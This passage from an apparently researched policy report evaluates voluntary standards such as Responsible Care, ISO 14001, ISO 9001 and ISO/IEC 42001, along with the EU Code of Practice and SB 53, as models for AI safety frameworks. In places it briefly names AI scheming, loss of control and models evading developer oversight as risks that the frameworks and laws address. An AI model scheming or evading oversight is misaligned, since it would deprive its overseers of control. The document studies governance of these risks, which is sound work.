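The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required companies to control these pollutants, so joining a code that also asked for pollution cuts added less of a burden for a company with a large share. The equipment that captures these pollutants does not prevent falls or tank explosions, so the instrument should not affect accidents directly.

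The 69% reduction is probably too high, though the code may have prevented some accidents. It implies that without the code, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with outside plants that had similar measured characteristics, and found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Their main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient test, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

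They attribute the contrast with pollution to what each improvement costs the company. Accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some of them by being more careful. The code encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and companies gained little from it because many of the pollutants were unregulated.

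The safety benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. The paper suggests that the code helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. If they had caught up, the code might still have done some good by spreading safer practices beyond its members.

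### What outside certification added

Responsible Care had an obvious weakness, since nobody independent checked whether companies followed it. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, phoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies the code required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced voluntary reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to give the required information.

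King and Lenox had proposed sanctions backed by "informed outsiders", and the association introduced part of what they proposed. From 2005 it required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor, who visited the member's headquarters and some of its facilities. Companies had to complete the first round of audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. They could choose an audit of Responsible Care alone or one that also covered ISO 14001.

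Responsible Care operated for years without outside audits, so researchers could test what adding them achieved. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

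One explanation is that the auditors checked a company's management system and not its emissions, so a dirty plant with a well-documented plan could pass. Even an auditor without the conflicts of interest that some scanning companies had in the card industry would have had to pass it.

The law had also come to require most of the code's activities from members and non-members alike, so even a strict audit could add only a limited amount. In a 2013 draft of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The association might have got more from certification if it had been introduced in 1989, when the code went further beyond the law.

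### ISO 14001 and legal compliance

ISO 14001 has produced more encouraging results. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan to improve them, assign responsibility to named people and correct the problems it finds. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions and is open to companies with poor records.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and measured how much time each spent in breach of government regulations. After accounting for each facility's earlier record and trying to correct for the possibility that law-abiding facilities are more likely to certify, they concluded that facilities certified to ISO 14001 complied better than they would have without certification.

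Potoski and Prakash think the standard works in two ways. Some facilities break the law because they don't know what it requires, and the review helps them find out. Others break it deliberately, and an outside auditor makes that harder. Certification also initially costs $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, so a company that wants only a badge may decide it isn't worth the money. They had no direct evidence for these explanations, and the cost argument is not entirely convincing, because a large company can afford certification without intending to change much.

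Legal compliance is also a narrower outcome than pollution, because a plant can obey every rule while releasing large amounts of chemicals that the law does not limit. Researchers disagree about whether certification is associated with less pollution. Prakash and Potoski found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certified facilities pollute less on average, and Toffel reached a similar conclusion in 2006. But according to Vidovic and colleagues' review of earlier research, King and his co-authors found in 2005 that certification was not correlated with reductions in emissions. They thought it mainly showed outsiders that a facility was working on its management system.

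### Certificates without real implementation

Facilities that implement ISO 14001 thoroughly perform better environmentally than uncertified ones, but facilities that implement it badly do not. As a group, certified facilities do not differ significantly from uncertified ones. Customers therefore learn little from the certificate unless they can also find out how the facility uses the standard, and few of them can.

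Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found a gap between what managers said about the standard and what people did. Each organisation had adapted the same standard to its own aims and constraints. Nine cases can't show how common this is, but they help to explain how a company can pass an audit by preparing the documents the auditor will ask for, without changing much of its daily work.

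Companies choose how seriously to take a standard as well as whether to adopt it, so the selection problem applies to implementation too. Managers who implement it thoroughly may already have cared about pollution, and they might have run a clean plant without the standard. Better implementation would therefore not necessarily bring every certified facility up to the level of the best.

### Why the results differ

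Outside audits do not explain the differences very well, although ISO 14001 had them and the early version of Responsible Care did not.

| Scheme and outcome | Outside audit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution, 1988–2001 | No | 15.9% higher |
| Responsible Care, accidents, 1988–2001 | No | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Responsible Care, pollution, 1996–2010 | Added in 2005 | No detectable effect of the audit |
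| Responsible Care, accidents, 1996–2010 | Added in 2005 | No detectable effect of the audit |
| ISO 14001, legal compliance | Yes | Better compliance |

Accidents fell without an audit, and adding one to Responsible Care made no detectable difference. In the successful cases, companies had their own reasons to improve, because accidents were expensive and regulators could penalise breaches of the Clean Air Act. The schemes may have helped managers do what was already in the company's interest. Cutting unregulated emissions was mostly a cost, and a code that called for cuts without setting an amount or penalising failure did not change that.

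Five results from two schemes are not enough to prove this, especially since Potoski and Prakash measured something different from the others. But the nuclear industry offers some support. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators, with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute inspected plants and had the backing of a government regulator. It twice showed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A trade association would find it hard to impose such a penalty itself, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

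For AI, this suggests that a voluntary standard would work best on risks that already cost the developer money, such as the theft of model weights, which are a valuable asset. It would probably do less about a model that helps someone attack the public, since most of the damage falls on people outside the company. For such risks, the standard would need a definite requirement and a penalty from outside the industry, and an audit of the company's risk-management procedures would be a poor substitute for either.

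Measuring whether an AI standard had worked would also be harder. The chemical studies compared thousands of plants, and there are too few frontier AI developers for a similar statistical comparison. Researchers would have to follow each company over time, using incident records and test results defined the same way at every company. Emissions reporting began two years before Responsible Care, which gave King and Lenox a baseline. Governments could create a baseline for AI by requiring these records and results before a standard takes effect.

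## ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 14001 belongs to a family of management-system standards. The best known, ISO 9001, covers quality and suits almost any organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI, and several large AI developers are already certified to it. The audit firm Coalfire points out that ISO's management-system standards share clause numbers, titles and text, so research on ISO 9001 gives some idea of what to expect from ISO/IEC 42001.

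That research is relevant to the fear that codification slows learning. A company that must show an auditor that it follows its own procedures may get better at what it already does but slower to try anything else. This would be a serious problem in AI safety, where developers still lack reliable methods for some of the worst risks.

### How certification works

The company decides which products, sites and activities its management system and certificate will cover, sets objectives for them, and writes down who does what. It hires a certification body to check the system against the standard. ISO does not certify companies, but national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Anthropic (2025), for example, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the audits follow a three-year cycle, according to Salesforce's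 *ISO 42001:2023*.

Google's ISO 9001 certificate, which EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued in July, shows how narrow certification can be. It covers only software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers of Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. A manual written by Google defines the boundaries of the system. The certificate carries a warning that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, because the auditors examine only a sample. It does not allow Google to label its products as certified.

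### Process work and new ideas

*Process management and technological innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) provides the best-known evidence that process standards discourage new ideas. Benner and Tushman studied process management, in which a company maps its routines, improves them and makes everyone follow the improved version. They expected this to reduce variation in how people work and to favour projects with quick, measurable benefits. For example, a maker of photographic film would find it easier to approve a better coating than an electronic sensor that might replace film.

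Benner and Tushman followed firms in the paint and photography industries for 20 years. They measured each firm's process management by its ISO 9000 certificates (the series that includes ISO 9001) and its innovation by its patents. A patent counted as exploitation if it built on knowledge the firm already had, and as exploration if it moved into areas new to the firm. In both industries, firms that did more process management produced more exploitative patents, both in number and as a share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration.

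The share of a firm's patents that are familiar rather than exploratory can rise without the firm exploring less. Suppose a firm files ten familiar and ten exploratory patents a year. If process work adds another ten familiar ones, their share rises from 50% to 67%, but the firm still files ten exploratory patents. Firms also chose when to certify. A firm whose technology had matured might have wanted both tighter processes and smaller improvements, without one causing the other.

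*Dynamic or static capabilities?*, a follow-up by Benner, avoids some of the problems with patents by looking at new products. It covers a decade in which photography companies were moving from film to digital technology and ISO 9000 was spreading through the industry. Companies with more process management tended to respond more slowly to new generations of digital technology, although the effect differed between established photography companies and newcomers. This is closer to what critics of codification fear, because the firms were slow to adapt when their whole field changed, but the study covers only one industry.

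### Companies that adopted ISO 9001

ISO 9001 seems to have been good for many of the companies that adopted it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters in California with similar companies that had not adopted it, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings.

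In the same study, injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. The benefit is modest, but ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent many accidents.

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A company may seek a certificate because it expects to grow, or because a large customer has offered it a contract if it gets certified. In the second case, the certificate helps the company by bringing in business, but that business is weak evidence that the company's work has improved.

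These findings do not contradict Benner and Tushman's, because a company can sell more of its existing products for years while exploring less, and the harm appears only when the technology changes. Benner and Tushman (2003), in *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, argue that process management helps organisations in stable conditions but is "fundamentally inconsistent" with anything beyond incremental change. This limit matters for frontier AI, which is among the least stable industries.

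### How far the patent findings apply to safety research

Much of the safety work at an AI company is routine and should be done the same way each time. Someone has to rerun the same tests on each new model, review who can access the model weights, and check that the misuse filters still work. If one team tests a model for a week and another tests the next model for an afternoon, the company cannot compare the results. A process standard would probably help make this work consistent, as it does in factories.

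Other safety work consists of looking for dangers that nobody has listed. OpenAI's first framework did not cover scheming, for example, and a team working only on the listed risks would have missed it. If auditors checked only whether developers had run the listed tests, managers would have a reason to move people from open-ended research to those tests. This part of Benner and Tushman's result seems most likely to transfer.

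The effect may be weaker in AI safety than in photography. Safety researchers mostly publish papers, and many work at universities or at testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which a developer's certificate would not cover. Competition may also reduce exploratory safety research much more than paperwork does. If a company would otherwise have cancelled such research to release a model sooner, a written requirement to do it could protect it.

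Benner and Tushman recommend shielding exploratory work from process management and running the two side by side in one organisation. An AI standard could do this by requiring developers to set aside staff and computing power for open-ended testing, without telling the testers what to do. An auditor could check that the company had provided the resources, but other researchers would have to judge whether the testers had used them well.

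### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set up, maintain and keep improving an AI management system. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes such a system as a set of policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. The standard lists 38 controls, and a company records which of them it applies in a "statement of applicability". Its certificate also specifies the role in which it applies them. A-LIGN's certificate for Automation Anywhere, a software company, covers it as a provider and user of AI.

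The standard lets each company choose its own targets. One developer might aim to answer 95% of complaints about harmful outputs within two days, while another might aim to block 99% of test requests for help with biological weapons. Both could satisfy the requirement to set objectives and track them. A developer could also lower its target and still conform, provided it followed its own procedure for changing targets.

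Nothing in the list of controls seems to address catastrophic risk specifically. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by a company that sells AI voice agents, gives headings that include internal organisation, resources, data, the life cycle of AI systems, their impacts, and relations with suppliers and customers. None mentions weapons, loss of control or capability thresholds. A developer could assess catastrophic risk under the heading on impacts, but it could also consider only privacy, bias and unreliable answers. Timing may partly explain the apparent omission, since Anthropic published the first developer framework only three months before the standard came out, too late for a committee to draw on it.

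### Who holds a certificate

The scopes in the table come from the companies' own publications: OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, Microsoft's overview and its announcement about Azure, Anthropic's list of its certifications, and an IBM article.

| Company | Scope of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Consumer and business AI products and models", as AI producer and provider |
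| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models (including OpenAI models on Azure) and Security Copilot |
| Anthropic | No scope given; appears in a list for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| IBM | Granite models |

OpenAI's scope is the broadest. It includes models as well as products, and the role of producer suggests it covers at least some development work, but it does not specify whether it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Customers also cannot check whether a particular product is covered in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), because its table covers security and privacy standards and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

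Google's and Microsoft's certificates cover products and services. Much of the danger that developer frameworks address arises earlier, when a company trains a model, stores its weights or lets its own staff use it. Microsoft's certificate for Azure also covers models that OpenAI trained. Presumably the auditors looked at how Microsoft selects and offers those models, since OpenAI's training runs are not part of Microsoft's management system.

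The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish. Neither the company's announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry register of security assessments, specifies what the certificate covers. Anthropic refers readers to its online Trust Center for the certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reveals little about the quality of a company's developer framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have one, yet SaferAI scored Google DeepMind well below Anthropic and OpenAI. IBM has one for its Granite models, although METR did not count it among the companies with a full framework in December 2025. xAI, by contrast, has a framework but does not claim certification in it. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) "references" ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026)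 shows a questionnaire about security controls, which companies answer themselves.

A certificate that most leading companies hold also gives none of them much advantage over the others. Knowledge at Wharton makes this point about process management in general, noting that even General Electric, long known for its process discipline, had turned to exploratory innovation to grow. A developer that wanted credit for unusually good safety practice would therefore have to show something besides ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

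### What companies tell their customers

OpenAI describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fairly accurately. The description includes the management system and the scope, and does not claim that OpenAI's models are safe. OpenAI also displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge that omits the system and scope.

In its Azure announcement, Microsoft wrote that the models "prioritize responsible innovation and are validated by an independent third party". However, the auditor validated a management system, and the standard does not require anyone to test whether a model is safe. On its Copilot page, Microsoft more carefully says that the third party validated how the company applies its risk management framework.

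Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, told customers that the certificate offered assurance that its AI services met industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations". According to Google Cloud's own compliance page, however, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Conforming to it can show that Google has a system for managing safety, but not that its services have reached any particular level of safety.

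Anthropic's announcement is a borderline case. It says the certificate "underscores our commitment to AI safety", and a company can be committed to something without having achieved it. But it also says the certificate builds on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. A reader could easily conclude that Schellman had examined the policy's capability thresholds, though the announcement doesn't say it did.

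These claims matter because customers can pass them on. Microsoft tells businesses that they can use Copilot's certificate in their own compliance assessment, although they still need an assessor for their own controls. A hospital's auditor might then accept the certificate as evidence about a model that Microsoft's auditor never tested.

### Newer schemes

Some newer schemes test AI products themselves. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, launched three in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

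The most direct of the three schemes tests applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. BSI can check whether their answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic content. It tests the finished application, so the results reflect the customer's own data and safeguards as well as the underlying model. Another scheme uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to examine how a company manages the risks of a particular product or model, and awards a certificate and a "Mark of Trust". The last prepares developers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the EU's AI Act. It is a pilot because BSI does not yet have the official status needed to issue formal certificates.

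A buyer can learn more about a product from these schemes than from a management-system certificate. But the properties that BSI measures in language models are those of a reliable business tool, and a model could do well on all of them and still help someone plan a cyberattack. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. BSI sells such validation, so it has an interest in the finding. If the finding is right, many buyers will trust a tool more because it has been validated, and some of them won't check what the validation covers.

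Singapore has proposed an international standard for the tests themselves. The draft, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI, and ISO and the IEC's joint AI committee considered it in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). It is meant to make results reproducible and comparable between organisations. When two developers report different red-teaming results, outsiders often cannot tell whether one model is safer or was tested less thoroughly. A common method would make this easier to judge, but it could also stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it, as NIST's password rules did.

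### Whether process standards age well

The main defence of ISO/IEC 42001 is that it avoids this problem by not prescribing a method. A duty to assess the impact of an AI system made sense for the chatbots of 2023 and makes just as much sense for agents that can work unsupervised for hours. Oracle, which helped develop the standard and holds certificates for several of its services, argues that a management system "can keep pace with technology" in a way that ad hoc checklists cannot. ISO 9001 offers some support for this argument, since EY CertifyPoint still used the 2015 edition when it reissued Google's certificate in July 2026, and the requirement to review one's procedures had not become outdated in those eleven years.

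The defence is convincing for the standard's text, but a company's own procedures can still go out of date. Suppose a developer wrote in 2024 that it would test every model on a particular benchmark, and by 2026 every new model gets a perfect score. The developer is still following its procedure. The standard requires continual improvement, so an auditor would have grounds to object, but only one who knows a good deal about AI testing would notice the problem. Photography firms had the same trouble with ISO 9000, even though its text could have applied to digital cameras as well as to film.

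A process standard also stays valid over time partly because it specifies so little about results. NIST could discover that its composition rule was wrong because the rule was based on a definite claim about what makes passwords harder to guess. No discovery about dangerous abilities could refute a requirement to have a policy and assign responsibilities. Codifying ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore low-risk, but the Responsible Care audits suggest that the standard may not change practice much by itself.

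Keeping the tests in a separate document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would combine some of the advantages of both. The committee could revise the tests without reopening ISO/IEC 42001, and a company's management system could refer to the current edition. But the committee would have to work much faster than ISO usually does, or the tests would be out of date by the time it published them.

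## The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its own targets. Legislators who codify developer frameworks must also decide how much to leave to companies. They can specify what every framework must include, or they can require each company to write and follow its own framework. The EU mainly took the first approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. California took the second in SB 53, which its governor signed that September.

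### How the EU drafted its Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Code's drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes these duties only briefly. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to fulfil them. Companies can choose other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

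Critics of codification fear that company employees will write their companies' practices into a standard. The European Commission reduced this danger by having independent experts write the Code, while companies and civil society groups commented on drafts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its chairs. Two of the vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, had already written about standards for advanced AI. The experts finished in about ten months, less than a third of the time ISO usually takes to develop a standard.

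The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, had sixteen safety and security commitments by the European Commission's count, and the final version has ten. This is weak evidence that companies got the Code weakened, because the drafters merged some commitments instead of deleting them. For example, outside assessment of models and protection for employees who report problems had their own commitments in the third draft, and the final chapter covers both under other headings. The drafters had already promised a simpler structure in the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But they also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", so they probably would have gone further in some places if they could.

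### What the Code took from company frameworks

The chapter's first commitment, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires each signatory to create a safety framework, implement it and keep it up to date. AI companies were already publishing documents of this kind. The chapter also adopts capability thresholds, which it calls "systemic risk tiers". A company must define these tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not yet reached.

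In December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks had capability thresholds, so this part of the Code mostly codifies existing practice. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA would have to add thresholds for any model that the rules cover. The leading companies might have to do more to make their thresholds measurable. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility". A qualitative threshold can presumably be measurable, but the company would at least have to specify which test results count as reaching it.

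The Code goes further beyond company practice in the risks it covers. Every signatory must assess four of these risks, and the table compares them with the threats each framework covered in December 2025, according to METR.

| Risk in the Code | Coverage in the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, but only six cover all four types |
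| Cyberattacks | Ten, plus Cohere on malware |
| Loss of control | Five cover it or something close, such as a model that copies itself; Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon cover only the automation of AI research |
| Harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind and NVIDIA |

Companies therefore had plenty of practice with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but much less with manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed it in April 2025, three months before the Code restored it as a risk to address. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, soon after Google signed the Code. The timing suggests that the Code may have prompted the change, although the company could have planned it anyway.

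METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what following the chapter involves. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. The developer runs quick tests during training, for example each time effective computing power doubles, and a full risk assessment before release. It repeats the full assessment every six months for its most capable model, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month. It also gives outside evaluators access to the model's reasoning and to a version with minimal safeguards, which makes hidden abilities easier to find. A developer can skip this outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

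The Code still leaves the most important decision to the company. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe risk tiers or their safeguards, so METR had to make up its own examples. One of its cyber tiers covers a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer could instead set the tier at forty hours. That threshold would also be measurable, but the developer's model could become considerably more dangerous before safeguards had to be added. The Code requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but it gives no figure comparable to aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

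### The state-of-the-art clause

The main obstacle to such a weak threshold is the Code's requirement that signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The Code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". What signatories must do therefore changes as the field advances, even if the text stays the same.

Taken literally, this requirement is extremely demanding. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only a little over half marks on SaferAI's scale, and even that might count only as best practice. Following the rest of the chapter does not seem to be enough either. METR based its example on the chapter but wrote in November 2025 that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

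Unlike an ordinary requirement, the clause could remove a bad rule without waiting for a committee. If NIST's password guideline had included such a clause, an agency that still relied on the composition rule in 2016 would have been in breach because the rule contradicted the research. The clause also makes it hard for companies to lower the standard together. If every leading developer dropped its promise to halt development, a court or regulator that looked only at industry practice might conclude that such promises were no longer expected. But the Code also refers to research, and findings about a danger remain even if companies stop acting on them. The tugboat owners in the 1932 case lost for a similar reason: the court considered what a radio could do, not just how many tugs had one.

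The disadvantage is that nobody can be sure what the clause requires at a given time. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, thinks a developer's tests for scheming are a year behind the research. The developer can reply that the newer tests are unproven, and the text does not settle the argument. The Commission may be reluctant to impose a large fine over such a vague word. The clause also has little effect where researchers have no good solution, because even the methods at the forefront of the field do not work well there.

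The AI Office will probably use the clause mainly to press companies privately for improvements. That could still be useful, but only if its staff understand the research at least as well as the company staff they talk to.

The Code's rules on updates support its state-of-the-art clause. Signatories have to notify the AI Office of their frameworks. METR's hypothetical developer reviews its framework at least once a year and after any important change that could make it inadequate, and logs its revisions. A company that weakened its framework would therefore have to explain the change to a regulator and still be able to argue that the new version was state-of-the-art. The Code does not forbid weakening a particular rule, which is sensible because some rules turn out to be useless.

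### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and saying that some measures went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories that August included no Chinese developers. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, but has to find its own way to show that it complies.

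The safety chapter was the only part of the Code that xAI accepted. xAI had weakened several of its own commitments that year, so it either thought it could meet the Code's requirements fairly easily or expected to have to do most of the work under the Act anyway. Either way, the chapter does not seem to have deterred a company whose safety practice many people considered poor.

Signing the Code brings some legal protection. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission said it would treat signatories who fell short at first as acting in good faith, and the AI Office would support them instead of penalising them. The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing does not make a company immune or protect it against lawsuits from people its model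 has harmed.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A fine of that size would matter even to a large developer, but the Commission would first have to prove a breach, which the state-of-the-art clause may make difficult.

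The Code may not remain the main text for long, because the AI Act lets companies rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published". European standards bodies began with systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, and general-purpose models do not yet have a harmonised standard. When one is published, companies that follow it will get a presumption of conformity, which is stronger protection than the Code gives because regulators must assume that these companies meet the duties the standard covers.

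Moving from the Code to a harmonised standard could raise or lower the requirements. The standard could fill the Code's gaps with agreed tests and thresholds. But company employees would have more influence in a standards committee than they had over the Code, and would have good reason to argue against a state-of-the-art clause. If they succeeded, companies could get better legal protection by following a less demanding text. The Commission could prevent this by requiring such a clause in its request to the standards bodies.

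### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that number of operations and sets no minimum revenue, so the Code can reach smaller companies.

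The signed text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The first is how the framework takes account of "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

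SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to standards but doesn't require it to adopt any. A company could write that it reviews relevant standards every year and uses those it finds helpful, and then use none of them. xAI's framework, which "references" ISO/IEC 42001 without claiming certification, suggests how lightly a company can treat the subject. The law doesn't set a minimum for the other nine subjects either. For example, a developer has to explain how it defines its thresholds but can set them as high as it likes.

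SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks that a framework has to address. Each must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Harmful manipulation is not on the list. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable, so companies still don't have to state how much risk they accept.

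However, SB 53 goes beyond what most companies had been doing on internal use. A large developer must assess the risk that a model it uses internally will evade its oversight, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. METR added a section on internal-use reports when it revised its example to cover SB 53 as well as the Code. A company subject to both may therefore end up with a better framework than either would produce alone.

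Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require them to.

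### Whether a company may weaken its framework

A developer can lawfully weaken its own framework under SB 53. Suppose a developer has promised in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold until outside testers have checked the safeguards. A new model passes the threshold, and the testers need two more months. If the developer releases the model before they finish, it has broken its framework, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the developer first changes the framework to let its own staff do the check, it can release the model without breaking that promise.

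The law attaches only a few conditions to such a change. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance with the framework. It does not have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one, and no official has to approve the change or the justification.

The 30 days may let a company release a model before the public learns of the change. A court might not accept this, because the law requires companies to publish the framework they comply with. When it released the model, the company would also have to summarise the steps it took under the framework, which would make the change hard to keep secret.

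The justification requirement is still an improvement. SaferAI compared successive frameworks in 2025 and found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. A large developer that made a material change of this kind in 2026 without explaining it would break the law. A written justification also gives journalists and employees something to criticise, and could help someone who later sues the company for negligence. But if all the leading developers gave the same reason, such as pressure from competitors, public criticism might have little effect on any of them.

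The law's small fines also limit what it can achieve. The maximum, $1 million per violation, is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. A company that would earn more than that from an early release might prefer to break its promise rather than face the embarrassment of changing it, although being found to have broken the law would also be embarrassing.

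SB 53 also has no mechanism for raising its requirements over time. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department could suggest covering more companies, but its yearly task does not include proposing additions to what frameworks must contain.

### New York and Illinois

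New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. That standard, which Congress could override, would require developers to publish and follow a framework but would not specify what the framework has to achieve.

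Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements and where it materially deviated from them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

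These rules address only some of the problems with card-industry certification. A developer still chooses and pays its auditor. It can't pay more for a good result, but it can hire a more lenient firm the following year. Publishing the audit report should help limit this, because the report has to describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Outsiders can then compare different firms' work, though how much they learn will depend on the redactions.

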